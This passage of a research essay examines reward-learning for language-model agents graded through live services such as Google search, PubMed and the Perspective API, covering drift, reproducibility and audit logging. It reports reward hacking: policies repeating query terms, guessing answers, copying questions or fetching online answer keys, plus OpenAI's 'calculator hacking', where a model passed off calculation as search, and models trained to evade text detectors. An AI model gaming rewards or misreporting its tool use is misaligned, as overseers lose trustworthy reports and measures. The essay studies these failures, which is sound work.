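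The unavoidable loss per round is of the order of (K·V_T/T)^(1/3), so it depends on V_T/T, the average change in payouts per round. If the total change grows in proportion to the number of rounds, the average loss never shrinks to zero, however long the gambler plays. Because of the cube root, halving this loss requires reducing the change per round to one-eighth.

The gambler has to decide how much to rely on old observations, which reduce the effect of noise but may describe payouts that no longer apply. *Nonstationary Stochastic Multiarmed Bandits* (Wei and Srivastava, 2021) shows that restarting at intervals, using only recent observations, and gradually discounting older ones can all achieve the best possible order of regret.

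Zhang (2026), in *Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits*, proved that some regret remains even when every play reveals an arm's exact payout, because an arm that looked bad may have improved since the gambler last tried it. With a budget of at most 1, this regret grows in proportion to V_T·√(KT). Similarly, if a policy had stopped using quotation marks and the search API began to handle them properly, the policy would never learn of the change, because none of its rollouts would contain them. Retries and stored results make rewards less noisy, but they don't make the policy try quotation marks again.

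The formulas don't transfer directly to language models. The formulas describe a worst case with separate arms, while a language model generalises from one query to another. A language model also keeps no list of old rewards to discard. Qu and colleagues used each batch of rollouts for one update and then discarded it, but the update's effect stayed in the model's parameters.

Another difference is that the gambler wants the payout, whereas the developer wants V, the actual quality of the answer. The policy should follow the reward when it changes because Apple has a new chief executive, but if the reward changes because a search engine has changed its ranking, a policy that follows it perfectly has learned only the new ranking.

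### How much of the variation comes from the service?

Fu, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *RE-Searcher*, ran search agents twice on the same 3,197 questions and counted how many each agent answered correctly in only one of the two runs. An agent based on OpenAI's GPT-4o did so on 8.32% of the questions, or about 266. For agents based on Qwen2.5, a family of smaller open models, the share answered correctly in only one run was similar to or larger than the share answered correctly in both.

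Two runs can differ because the model chooses its words partly at random or because the search engine returns something different. Fu and colleagues don't name the search engine in this test, so we can't tell from the figures how much each cause contributed. In another experiment, they replaced, added or deleted one word in search queries and compared the results before and after. The similarity often fell below 0.6, on a scale where 1 means the same content. The search engine came from Search-R1, an earlier agent that trained on a stored copy of Wikipedia. That copy doesn't change, so the differences in results came entirely from the changes in wording, and were much larger than those changes.

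A developer who attributes every difference between two live runs to the service will overestimate the service's effect, because the model's behaviour can also vary between runs. Resending the recorded queries from one run would reveal changes in the service while holding the model's behaviour fixed. Running the model twice on stored results would show how much its behaviour varies when the service's responses stay the same.

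Fu and colleagues reduced the inconsistency by training their agent to state a goal before each search and then judge whether the results had met it. Their larger agent answered 8.74% of questions correctly only once, a share close to GPT-4o's. During training, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini checked those judgements and contributed to the reward, so this method made the reward depend on another live service.

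Qu and colleagues go further and call the noise and instability of real environments the primary bottleneck in training such agents. They cite results on GAIA, a set of research questions for AI assistants. Reinforcement learning on the live web raised *AgentCPM-Explore*'s score from 60.1% to 63.9%, while their own agent, of the same size, rose from 55.6% to 71.3% with more than 700 stable training steps on stored pages. They attribute the smaller gain to unstable live services. But *AgentCPM-Explore* describes filtering out that instability and doesn't blame it for the final score. The two projects also used different training questions, and Qu and colleagues made theirs harder partway through. Before that change, their agent had levelled off at 64.7%, close to *AgentCPM-Explore*'s final score, even though it had trained without any live service.

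## Can a training run be repeated or audited afterwards?

Repeating the training of *AgentCPM-Explore* under steadier conditions could help show how much unstable services held it back. Whether that is possible depends on what counts as repeating it.

An exact rerun executes the same code and produces a model with identical parameters. This requires the service to return the same response to every query as it did the first time, in the same format.

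Replicating a result requires less than repeating a training run exactly. Someone trains new models by the same methods and checks whether the original conclusion holds, for instance that one reward produces more accurate answers than another. The service can have changed in the meantime, as long as the change doesn't favour one method over the other.

An auditor picks a single rollout and works out why it received its reward, for example why it scored 0.7 and not 0.6. The auditor can do this even if the service no longer exists, provided the developer kept both the service's response and the grader.

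### Why a random seed is not enough

Language models choose their words partly at random, so developers often fix the seed, the number from which a program generates its random choices. If a program uses no outside data, the same seed should give the same run, although results may still differ slightly because processors that add the same numbers in a different order can round differently. The seed does not control what an outside service such as Google returns during the run.

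Suppose four answers make nine claims each, and Google's results support 8, 7, 6 and 5 of them. Under the precision term of the Meta reward, F/(T+1), the answers score 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5. On the rerun, a search snippet has changed, and one claim in the second answer is no longer supported.

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original reward | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
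| Original advantage | +1.34 | +0.45 | −0.45 | −1.34 |
| Reward on the rerun | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Advantage on the rerun | +1.61 | −0.23 | −0.23 | −1.15 |

The update now discourages an answer that it reinforced the first time, so the policy enters the next step with slightly different parameters.

To pick a word, the software draws a number between 0 and 1, which the seed determines. Suppose it draws 0.4000 at a point where the policy might write "author" or "writer" in a query. In the original run, "author" had a probability of 0.4003, which is above the draw, so the software picked it. After the altered update, the probability is 0.3998, so with the same draw the software picks "writer". The search engine then receives a different query and returns different pages, and the rest of the rollout differs too.

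Such switches are rare for any one word but likely over a whole step. If the boundary between two words moves by 0.0005, the chance of a switch is one in 2,000 per word, and the chance of at least one switch in a 2,000-word rollout is 63%. *DeepSeek-R1* sampled 512 rollouts at every step. With that many, one changed search result would almost certainly alter some of the next step's rollouts, and through them every later step. The two runs might still produce equally good models, which would make the second run a successful replication but not an exact rerun.

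### Services that closed or changed

Repeating a training run requires a service that can still answer its queries. On 12 May 2025, Microsoft announced that it would close its Bing Search APIs on 11 August, which PPC Land noted gave developers about 90 days to move. Existing customers lost access along with new ones, although Thurrott's *Microsoft is Retiring Bing Search APIs* mentions reports that larger customers such as DuckDuckGo would be unaffected. Microsoft recommended Grounding with Bing Search, which feeds results to AI agents. PPC Land put its price at 40% to 483% above the old one and described the change as a move away from raw search data. A grader that reads a ranked list of results can't simply switch to a product like that. The developer would have to choose another search engine and run a different experiment, which would usefully test whether the method works there but wouldn't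 repeat the original run.

In September 2025, Google removed a setting that let programs request up to 100 results in a single search. SerpApi, a company that sells access to Google's results, had noticed the setting failing sometimes since early 2023 and more often since the start of 2025. Search Engine Land's *Google Search rank and position tracking is a mess right now* described the disruption to tools that relied on the setting. DemandSphere, a data company, had to explain to customers in *Google SERP results showing 10 results only* that their apparent falls in ranking did not mean their sites had moved. The change would not have affected the Meta grader, which keeps at most ten results, but a reward that counts known documents among the first 100 results would have dropped overnight for the same query.

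The best numbers on closures come from ToolBench, a 2023 collection of tasks that a model solves by calling public APIs. Some months after its release, Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *StableToolBench*, had GPT-4 Turbo write calls to the APIs, and only 44.4% succeeded. Closures don't account for all the failures, because some APIs refused authorisation and some calls failed through faults in ToolBench's local documentation, which the team later fixed. They also reran four published methods on one group of tasks, and all four scored lower than in the original paper. To check that unavailable APIs could cause such a drop, they disabled 10%, 20% and 50% of the working tools, and performance fell considerably.

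Besides affecting test results, API closures shrink training sets. *CodeTool* (2025) built its reward model's training data from the ToolBench APIs that were still accessible. Anyone who repeats the procedure later will probably have fewer APIs to start with. Even an API that stays open can change its behavior, and *ParaTool* (2026) mentions new quotas and changed response formats among the causes.

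### Buying Google's results from a reseller

Many of the projects described so far bought Google's results from Serper, a reseller, so either company could change what the grader or policy received without notice. In the earlier notation, S_t(q) becomes P_t(S_t(q)), where P_t stands for everything the reseller does. Serper decides which country the query comes from, how to extract the links from Google's page, and what to do when Google refuses the request.

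Resellers also depend on access that Google is trying to cut off. Google's guidelines have long prohibited automated rank checking, according to Search Engine Journal. Google sued SerpApi in December 2025, accusing it in *Why we’re taking legal action against SerpApi’s unlawful scraping* of bypassing security measures that protect copyrighted content in search results. Novaknown's *Judge Throws Out Google's Scraping Suit Against SerpApi a Second Time* (2026) reports that SerpApi has about 42 staff and that its customers include Nvidia and Perplexity.

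So far Google has lost. On 20 July 2026 a federal judge in California dismissed every claim, some of them permanently, and gave Google 21 days to revise the rest. PPC Land (2026) reported that the ruling depended on whether Google's anti-bot system protects copyrighted work in the sense the law requires. In August Google filed a revised complaint with details of its content licences, which Southern (2026) described in *Google Amends SerpApi Suit With Content Licensing Terms*. The judge dismissed that version on 9 November and gave Google until 30 November to try again. If it did not, the case would end with prejudice, meaning that Google could not bring the same claims again. *Google Loses Another Round in Legal Battle Against SerpApi Over Search Scraping* (Schwartz, 2026) stresses that the judge did not find the scraping lawful. The rulings also don't decide whether a customer may train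 a model on results bought from a reseller. Separately, SerpApi (2026) has sued a rival reseller, SearchApi, over technology it accuses a former associate of taking.

For a training run, Google's technical measures may matter more than its lawsuit. *Google returns wrong results on 11% of DemandSphere's daily rank checks* (Rijo, 2026) describes events mostly through the experience of DemandSphere, which collects Google results at scale. Its founder says that in July US authorities seized a large network of home internet connections that such companies used to pass for ordinary visitors. In late August, Google disguised the addresses behind its links, and DemandSphere's *URLs in Google SERPs are being masked* (2026) records a workaround the same day. Heavier blocking began around 11 September, and *Third-Party Google Rank Tracking Not Fully Working Now* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that many tools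 were still having trouble a month later.

Google also began to return false results to automated visitors, according to several of these companies. Nozzle's *Poisoned Google SERPs* examined 29.9 million results pages and judged 22.6% of them affected, with a peak of 43.5% on 30 September. DemandSphere's figure is about 11%. Ahrefs' *An update on Google's poisoning of search results* (2026) gives a range of 5% to 20%, depending on the data provider. All three companies sell search data and have customers to reassure, and their figures differ too much to establish the true rate. The Ahrefs range is the most useful figure because it suggests that the choice of data provider can change the error rate fourfold.

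These companies were tracking website rankings, not training runs. If the same rates applied to the Meta grader, the average answer, which has 23 claims, would have about one search affected through the best provider and four or five through the worst. Two developers could then run identical code in the same week and train on noticeably different rewards.

### Comparing methods from different months

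Suppose one paper reports that an agent trained in March answers 50% of a set of questions correctly, and another reports 55% for an agent trained in October. The higher score may come from a better method, but it may also come from an improved search engine or a better reseller, either of which could have affected training, testing or both.

In *BrowseComp-Plus*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) showed how much the search tool can affect an agent's scores during testing. They started from BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 difficult research questions that agents normally answer with live search. They objected that live search APIs change constantly and outsiders can't inspect them, so a score mixes the agent's skill with the quality of the search. They replaced live search with a fixed collection of 100,195 web pages.

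The team used OpenAI's o3 model to search the web for pages that supported each known answer, but it failed on 124 questions. The team dropped another 137 because it couldn't download at least one cited page, in some cases because o3 had invented the address. Fourteen student annotators then spent more than 400 hours checking the remaining 1,005 questions and kept 830. This process removed about a third of the original test, and the questions left may lean towards those whose evidence o3 could find.

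Because the pages were fixed, the team could change the search tool without changing anything else. BM25 is an older method that matches words, and Qwen3-Embedding-8B is a neural network that matches meanings.

| Model | Correct with BM25 (%) | Correct with Qwen3-Embedding-8B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6 | 35.4 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15.5 | 36.1 |
| o3 | 49.3 | 63.5 |
| GPT-5 | 55.9 | 70.1 |

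Claude Opus 4 scores less than a point higher than GPT-4.1 with either tool. But a reader who took GPT-4.1's score from a paper that used the better tool, and Opus 4's from one that used BM25, would conclude that GPT-4.1 was 20 points ahead. Two versions of Google a few months apart probably differ much less than these two tools, but the differences that papers report between training methods are often small too. *CAFE* (2026) tested a seven-billion-parameter agent on the fixed collection and got 7.7% of answers exactly right, against 6.8% for the same model trained with ordinary GRPO, a difference of seven or eight questions. Because the collection was fixed, a change in the search engine can't have caused that difference, but luck in training could have.

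A fixed test also stays usable. *CORE* (2026), published 15 months after *BrowseComp-Plus*, used the same 830 questions and the same pages. Rebuilding the collection the same way would now be harder. To find misleading pages, Chen, Ma and colleagues sent about seven queries per question to SerpApi and took up to 100 results for each. A month after their paper appeared, Google removed the option of 100 results, so each of those queries would now take about ten requests.

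Freezing the test doesn't remove differences that arose in training. To compare two methods that train on live search, a developer can train both in the same weeks through the same provider, so that any change in the service affects both. This roughly doubles the search bill. If the better method also performs better in another month and with another provider, that is stronger evidence for it than an exact rerun, which would only reproduce any peculiarities in Google's original results.

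### What a log can and cannot show

For an audit, the developer has to record the service's responses as they arrive. A complete log would hold at least the following.

| Item | What it lets an auditor check |
|---|---|
| The query as sent, with its settings | Whether software changed the policy's wording, as *SearchArt* does when it removes quotation marks |
| Time and region of the request | Whether rollouts in one group searched on different days or from different places |
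| Provider, errors, retries and use of stored results | Whether a backup engine or an old copy supplied the response |
| The full response | Which results came back, and in what order |
| The text of every page the software opened | What a page contained before its owner edited or deleted it |
| The grader's version, instructions and output | How the evidence became a reward |
| The rewards of the whole group | How the reward became an advantage |

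Storage is not much of an obstacle. The run by Qu and colleagues included about 27 million page visits. At 32,000 characters per page, the average in *BrowseComp-Plus*, the text would take up around 900 gigabytes uncompressed, which fits on one ordinary disk. Getting permission to store and share the text could be harder, because a provider's terms might let a customer use results but not keep them or pass them on, and the pages themselves belong to other people.

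The log should include the grader's output because a version number may not be enough to reproduce it. Guo and colleagues had GPT-3.5 judge whether each of 200 tasks was solvable, as ToolBench does. Over six passes, the number judged solvable ranged from 116 to 168. A developer who kept only the evidence and the judge's name could get a different verdict when running the judge again. Rescoring also fails when the operator has retrained the model behind a service, as happened with Perspective.

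A log doesn't contain responses to queries that the developer never sent. If a rerun repeats every calculation exactly, every query will already be in the log, but one rounding difference or any deliberate change to the method is enough to produce a new one. For example, Guo and colleagues collected 28,388 usable records of past API calls from ToolBench's training and test data, but their new experiments on the same benchmark added another 136,592.

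The same gap limits what an auditor can explain. An auditor with a good log can establish that a true claim failed because none of the ten snippets mentioned it. Whether a plainer wording would have passed depends on what the search engine would have returned that day, and today's engine can give only a rough idea of that.

A complete log can also mislead an auditor, because the search results it records may be false. Nozzle reports that nothing on a false results page shows that it replaced the real one, and that it detected the false pages by comparing each search term's results with earlier results for the same term. Training logs seldom contain such a history, since a grader may search for a claim only once. The auditor would reconstruct the reward correctly, but from results that no ordinary Google user saw.

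An outside auditor must also decide whether to trust the log. Resending a sample of the recorded queries can't show whether the log is accurate, because a mismatch could mean that the developer altered the record or that Google changed its ranking. If the reseller keeps records, the auditor could compare them with the developer's log. A developer could also publish a cryptographic hash of each day's log, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file. This would make later tampering detectable, but it would not prove that the entries were accurate when the developer wrote them.

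## Does the model learn the truth or the habits of the service?

A search engine that never changed would make training runs easier to repeat, but it would also never correct its mistakes. If a page with a popular myth ranked first for a query, it would always rank first, and a policy that stated the myth would earn reward each time.

Suppose the reward and the true quality of an answer are on the same scale. The reward then has three parts:

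R = V + h + ε

V is the quality, h is the error that recurs every time the grader scores the same answer, and ε is random error, such as the effect of a dropped connection. Averaging over many calls shrinks only the random error. Over 100 calls, a random error of typical size 0.2 falls to about 0.02, but a repeated error of 0.1 stays at 0.1 however many calls are averaged. The group-relative advantage cancels any part of h that all the rollouts in a group share, but the rest affects the update in the same way as a real difference in quality.

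In a hypothetical example, two policies write answers containing many factual claims, and a checker searches the web to accept or reject each claim. Policy A is fairly careful, and its errors are unusual, so few web pages repeat them. Policy B repeats claims that are popular on the web, including wrong ones, so the checker finds many pages that support them.

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
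| Claims that are true | 80% | 60% |
| True claims the checker accepts | 95% | 95% |
| False claims the checker accepts | 5% | 90% |
| Share of all claims accepted | 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.77 | 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.90 = 0.93 |

Policy B makes twice as many false claims as policy A and still gets the higher score, because the checker's leniency depends on which false claims a policy makes, and the policy can change which ones it makes. Leniency alone would not reverse the order. If the checker accepted 90% of false claims from both policies, A would score 0.94 and B 0.93. With A's figures fixed, B overtakes A once the checker accepts more than half of B's false claims.

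Longer answers make the wrong result more likely. If each claim passes or fails independently and each answer has ten claims, an answer from B outscores one from A about 76% of the time. With 50 claims, this rises to about 98%.

It is hard to say how often real checkers accept popular errors. The human labels that Song and colleagues collected for VeriScore can't show this, because people labelled the claims using the same search results as the grader.

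### A policy that learned to search PubMed

*DeepRetrieval* shows how much a policy can gain by adapting to a live search engine. Jiang and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a three-billion-parameter model, medical research questions that specified the patients, the treatment, the alternative to compare it with, and the outcome. Each question came from a systematic review, a survey that tries to cover every relevant study, and the model had to find the studies that the review cited. It wrote some reasoning and then a query, which a program sent to PubMed or to ClinicalTrials.gov, the US register of clinical trials. The reward depended on recall, the share of those studies that appeared in the first 3,000 results.

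The reward rose in steps with recall. Recall of at least 70% earned 5 points, at least 50% earned 4, and so on down to 0.1 for at least 5%, while anything lower earned −3.5. If the list had 27 studies, finding two earned 0.1 and finding one earned −3.5. If one of those two dropped out of PubMed's results, the reward would fall by 3.6 points, which is more than it would rise if the policy improved its recall from 10% to 40%.

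The trained model found far more of the studies than any earlier system. The models in the table below reasoned before writing their queries, except for LEADS and those marked otherwise. LEADS is a seven-billion-parameter model that learned by imitating example queries.

| Who wrote the query | Recall on PubMed (%) | Recall on ClinicalTrials.gov (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (the question as it stood) | 10.36 | 18.01 |
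| Qwen2.5-3B before training | 6.59 | 6.09 |
| GPT-4o | 17.59 | 16.25 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.94 | 18.33 |
| LEADS, the earlier best | 24.68 | 32.11 |
| *DeepRetrieval*, no reasoning | 51.90 | 53.31 |
| *DeepRetrieval* | 65.07 | 63.18 |

On both sites, queries can combine terms with AND and OR, and the skill is mostly in choosing which terms to require. One test question was whether the drug desmopressin reduces the need for blood transfusions around surgery, and the list had 27 studies. GPT-4o's query required "perioperative", "desmopressin" and "blood transfusion", and found four of them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's query allowed alternatives for the first two terms and found 20. The trained policy's query required "DDAVP", another name for the drug, and at least one of four broader terms, including "desmopressin" itself. It also required "Randomized Controlled Trial".

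The question doesn't mention randomised trials, but systematic reviews of treatments often include only such trials, so the phrase probably helped the policy match the reviewers' lists, which served as the answer key. If so, the policy learned what reviewers tend to include as well as how PubMed handles queries. A doctor who wanted case reports on the same drug would get worse results from that query than from a plainer one.

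Recall also doesn't measure how many irrelevant papers come back. A query that returned all 27 studies among 2,973 others would get a perfect score. That suits teams writing systematic reviews, who expect to sift through thousands of abstracts, but it suits few other users.

Training without the reasoning step produced stranger queries. Early in that run, long queries earned high rewards, and by step 600 the policy was repeating terms such as "ovarian atrophy" many times in a single query. Jiang and colleagues stopped the run early because it was slow, yet its recall on PubMed was twice the earlier best. A developer who looked only at the reward would have thought the run was a great success.

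The policy could do well with more than one style of query. When Jiang and colleagues trained a Llama model of similar size on PubMed, it wrote much shorter queries than the Qwen model and reached about the same recall.

### Guessing the answer before searching for it

In separate tests, Jiang and colleagues trained the model to find passages in a stored copy of Wikipedia with BM25, an older method that matches words. The reward depended on the rank of the first passage that contained an accepted answer. The model learned to guess the answer and put the guess in the query. For example, one question in the trivia dataset TriviaQA is who founded the off-Broadway theatre where *Hair* had its premiere, and a query containing the name Joseph Papp will bring up passages about Papp much more reliably than one that describes the theatre.

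To measure this, Jiang and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet find and remove guessed answers in the queries. The paper's main text reports guesses in 41.5% of queries on TriviaQA, 22.1% on Natural Questions (real questions typed into Google) and 4.6% on SQuAD, whose questions come from particular Wikipedia paragraphs. An appendix gives higher figures (56.9%, 33.4% and 10.5%) without explaining the difference, but the ranking is the same. Removing the guesses made retrieval much worse on TriviaQA and hardly affected it on SQuAD, so the apparent search skill on TriviaQA came in large part from memory.

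Guessing first can be a sensible way to search, because searching for a correct guess turns up a page that confirms it. But a wrong guess turns up pages about the wrong person, and a model that reads them may take them as support. The reward could not distinguish these cases well, because it required only that a passage contain an accepted answer, whatever the passage was about. For a question about which *Star Trek* film was *The Wrath of Khan*, the accepted answers were "II", "2" and "two", so a passage on an unrelated subject could qualify by containing the word "two".

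Other tricks worked because of how BM25 calculates its scores. When asked to find evidence on the claim that Ron Dennis is unemployed, the trained policy wrote a query in mock logic, saying that Dennis is a person and employed, or Dennis is a person and unemployed. The logic adds no information, but the query contains his name four times. Repeating a word in a BM25 query normally gives it more weight, so the article on Dennis, a former Formula One team boss, came first. GPT-4o's query used many synonyms for "unemployed" and returned articles on job hunting.

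### When is fitting an engine the skill a developer wants?

Knowing PubMed's syntax is a useful skill for a policy that will search PubMed for its users, just as it is for a medical librarian. In the medical tests, the policy also could earn reward only by finding real papers. The lists of correct studies came from published reviews, so PubMed's ranking did not affect them.

The same fit becomes a defect if the policy moves to another engine or the engine changes. In *SearchArt*, quotation marks often made the search API return nothing, so avoiding them is sensible with that API but a handicap elsewhere. The developer can at least detect this kind of defect, because performance falls.

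When a search engine's results decide what counts as true, a policy's fit to that engine is a defect from the start. The Meta grader uses Google's snippets to decide whether a claim earns credit, so a policy that fits Google's results is partly changing what it asserts. As it does so, performance rises on the only measure the developer has.

Imagining a perfect service in place of the real one can separate the two cases. A perfect PubMed would return every relevant study for a plain question. The trained policy's odd queries would then be unnecessary, but they would not have made the papers any less true or relevant. With a perfect fact-checker, Policy B's score would drop from 0.93 to 0.60 and Policy A's would rise from 0.77 to 0.80. A developer who had trained towards Policy B would have to undo the training.

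### Copying the question

A policy can sometimes fit a retriever without rewriting the question at all. In *SAGE*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model, to rewrite questions for BGE, a neural retriever that ran on their own machines. When they reproduced *DeepRetrieval* and another rewriting method in this setting, the policies tended to settle on returning the user's question unchanged.

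Copying the original question was safer than rewriting it, because even reasonable changes of wording often lowered the score. On HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from more than one document, the original questions scored 0.663 on a scale from 0 to 1 that gives more credit when relevant documents rank near the top. Rewrites by the untrained model scored 0.637, and rewrites by the larger Qwen3-8B scored only 0.430.

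Wang and colleagues think this happened partly because the retriever had trained on these same benchmarks and become sensitive to their exact phrasing. Jiang and colleagues had noticed the same thing. BGE's developers had trained it on the training questions from HotpotQA, and on that benchmark *DeepRetrieval* raised BGE's score only from 70.0 to 70.1 out of 100. It raised the score on a set of science questions from 31.1 to 36.1 with Contriever, a retriever that had not trained on the questions in the test. The comparison is rough because the benchmarks differ, but it fits the explanation.

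The instructions also contributed. *DeepRetrieval*'s prompt for neural retrievers included an instruction to return the original query if no expansion would help, and Wang and colleagues object to a similar instruction in the other method they reproduced. They used HotpotQA and their own training method to test the effect of the instructions.

| Instructions and reward | Retrieval score | Questions the policy changed |
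|---|---|---|
| Prompt tells the model to keep good questions | 0.671 | 50.9% |
| Prompt encourages rewriting | 0.694 | 95.1% |
| Prompt encourages rewriting, with a small penalty for copying | 0.692 | 99.8% |

Wang and colleagues describe the copying as reward hacking, but their results suggest a milder interpretation. The policies that rewrote more also scored higher on the measure the reward was based on, so a policy that copied was missing out on reward. It had stopped exploring before it found the better queries. The penalty then forced the policy to change nearly every question but brought no gain, perhaps because some questions were best left alone.

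Jiang and colleagues could explain the small gains because BGE's developers publish a list of its training data. A developer who trains against Google has no such list, and would find it much harder to tell whether the policy copies questions because they are good queries or because Google has tuned its ranking on very similar questions.

### Calculator hacking

Readers can trace the behaviour in *DeepRetrieval* and *SAGE* to the reward because the papers publish both. A case at OpenAI is harder to interpret. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser tool as a calculator but presents the action as a search. Calculator hacking by GPT-5.1 had the highest rate of any misaligned behaviour in the study. It was also the only new kind of misalignment OpenAI identified in the roughly 1.3 million ChatGPT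 conversations it analysed from August 2025 to March 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) lists it among deceptive behaviours as "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations".

OpenAI classes the behaviour as reward hacking, but neither document explains which reward produced it or whether that reward involved a live service. It therefore isn't evidence that live services distort training. It does show that judging a policy from a log of its tool calls can be misleading, because a simple count of browser calls would include sums that the model had passed off as searches.

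### Machine-written pages and posted answers

A search engine can have source bias, a tendency to rank text written by a language model above human text with the same meaning. If a grader used such an engine, more of its evidence would come from machine-written pages. Language models trained on similar text probably share some errors, so these pages would be more likely than human-written ones to confirm the policy's mistakes. Policy B gained its advantage this way, because its errors matched the checker's sources.

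The policy's wording could also affect the reward, because the Meta grader uses each claim as its own search query. Suppose the grader finds support for a true claim 60% of the time when it is worded plainly, and 70% of the time when it is worded in a chatbot's polished style. Training would then favour the polished style, although both versions are equally accurate.

The case for both effects rests on reasoning, without measurements from a training run. A developer could test the first by scoring the same claims twice, once with all the search results and once without the machine-written pages. But someone would have to identify those pages, and software for detecting machine-written text is easy to fool.

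Live search creates a different problem when the answers to the training questions are online. Many of these questions come from public datasets, and a search may return a copy of the dataset. Suppose one rollout in a group of four searches for the exact text of the question, finds the answer key and answers correctly, while the other three research the question and fail. The update then makes searching for the key more likely and the research in the other three rollouts less likely.

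The answer is correct, so the grader should accept it, but it doesn't show that the agent can do research, which is what the developer wanted to teach. The effect on the average score could be small. If 5% of questions have answers online and the agent gets all of those and 40% of the rest right, it scores 43% overall. The effect on behaviour could be larger, because the agent could learn to start by pasting the whole question into the search box. That would work reliably on those few questions but would usually waste a search on private ones. Blocking copies of the dataset would help, but only against copies the developer knows about.

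### Would the habits vanish on another service?

A developer might reply that these habits are shallow and matter little. A few hundred training steps may teach a policy some tricks about one search engine on top of a general ability to search and check facts, and the tricks would stop helping elsewhere. *ProMMSearchAgent* gives this some support, because its training on stored Wikipedia carried over to live search.

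The reply confuses two meanings of "vanish". The reward for a habit may vanish on a new service, but the habit itself continues because the policy's parameters haven't changed. A policy that had learned to avoid quotation marks would keep avoiding them, and further training might not correct this.

Services may also share habits. A myth that is popular across the web will probably rank highly on several search engines, and a model trained with any of them will be rewarded for repeating it.

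The best evidence that a learned trick can carry over comes from research on detectors, which try to tell whether a person or a language model wrote a text. In *Language Model Detectors Are Easily Optimized Against*, Nicks, Mitchell and colleagues (2024) trained language models with a detector's score as the reward, so a model received a higher reward when its text looked more human to the detector. They used both open-source and commercial detectors, and limited how far the trained model could move from the original.

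Nicks and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model against a detector from OpenAI. They measured detection by AUROC, the chance that a detector rates a random machine-written text as more machine-like than a random human one. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. Less than a day of training lowered the detector's AUROC from 0.84 to 0.62. The model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary web text, rose only from 8.7 to 9.0, so the model had lost little of its general ability. When they allowed the perplexity to reach 9.9, the AUROC fell to 0.30, which means that the detector usually rated the machine's text as more human than the human text.

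A language model wrote all of these texts, so none of the increase in reward can reflect an increase in human authorship. In the earlier notation, V stayed at zero and the whole gain came from h. Nicks and colleagues also found that the trained models became better at evading detectors not used in training, so switching detectors would not have exposed the problem.

That experiment trained for evasion deliberately, whereas a developer who rewards factual answers hopes to avoid anything similar. Detectors may also be more alike than search engines are. Still, the result shows that a habit learned from one service can carry over to another, so agreement between two services is weak evidence that a policy has learned what its developer wanted.

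### How a service swap could settle the question

The direct test is to train on one service and evaluate on another, with human judgement as a third measure. Suppose a developer trains two copies of a model to write accurate answers, one with a grader that searches service A and the other with a grader that searches service B. Both graders then score both copies and the untrained model, and people check a sample of the claims. The table below uses invented results to show the share of claims that each grader and the human checkers accept.

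| | Grader with service A | Grader with service B | Human judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| After training on service A | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| After training on service B | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.59 |

Training on service A raised the score by 0.25 as measured by service A, 0.15 by service B and 0.08 by human judges. About 0.10 of the gain was therefore specific to service A. Another 0.07 showed up on both services but not with the human judges, which suggests that the two services share some habits. The remaining 0.08 was real improvement. A developer who had skipped the human judges would have estimated it at 0.15, almost twice as much.

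Training a second copy on service B checks whether service B is just stricter, so that no model could gain much on it. In this example, the second copy gained 0.25 on service B and only 0.12 on service A. Each copy gained more on the service it had trained with, which strictness alone can't explain. Training several copies on each service would show how much of the difference is luck.

The human judges must not check claims by searching service A or B and trusting the first result, or they will repeat the errors the experiment is meant to find. They need primary sources where these exist, and they should not know which model wrote an answer. Reliably detecting a gain of 0.08 would take about 600 independent claims per model. In practice it would take more, because claims in the same answer tend to be right or wrong together.

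For a policy that writes search queries, the test needs no human judges, because the list of studies to find is already independent of the engine. Jiang and colleagues published results for each model on the engine it had trained on, either PubMed or ClinicalTrials.gov. If the two models were swapped, a drop in recall would be hard to interpret, because the sites hold different kinds of documents. Testing the PubMed model on Europe PMC, a separate search engine that covers PubMed's abstracts, would be a cleaner comparison. If the model kept most of its 65% recall there, it would have learned something general about searching medical papers. If recall fell towards the untrained model's 7%, most of what it had learned would have been specific to PubMed.

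## What does the history of the Perspective API show?

Google's Perspective API shows how a live third-party service can behave in practice, because researchers tested it for almost a decade while developers were building models with it. Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched it in 2017 as a free tool that scored online comments for toxicity. Developers later used its scores to filter training data, reward models during training and grade the finished models. Jigsaw will close the service on 31 December 2026.

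### What the score meant

Perspective scored comments from 0 to 1 for toxicity, insults, threats and other attributes. Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that would probably make someone leave a discussion. The example comment in Google's *Get started with Perspective API* scores 0.9.

That score means the model was fairly sure the comment was toxic, not that the comment was very toxic, as *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) points out. If a developer used 1 minus the score as a reward, a policy could be penalised more for an obvious but mild insult than for a veiled threat. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) adds that Jigsaw normalised the scores on data that was half toxic and half not. Real forums don't have that balance,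 so a score of 0.9 there doesn't mean that 90% of such comments are toxic.

*A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes how Jigsaw and Google built the later version. Many earlier classifiers used a fixed vocabulary, which misspellings and emoji could defeat, so the new model read text byte by byte. It first learned to fill gaps in text from web pages and from about 4.6 billion messages and comments, then to score toxicity from 38 million records that people had labelled.

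Much of this text came from Perspective's users. Jigsaw could keep the text it scored unless the sender set the "doNotStore" option, and Google's *commentanalyzer api* describes how users can submit corrected scores. A policy's rollouts could therefore have ended up in the training data for a later version of its own grader. People labelled that data, so training on it may well have made the grader better at judging machine-written text.

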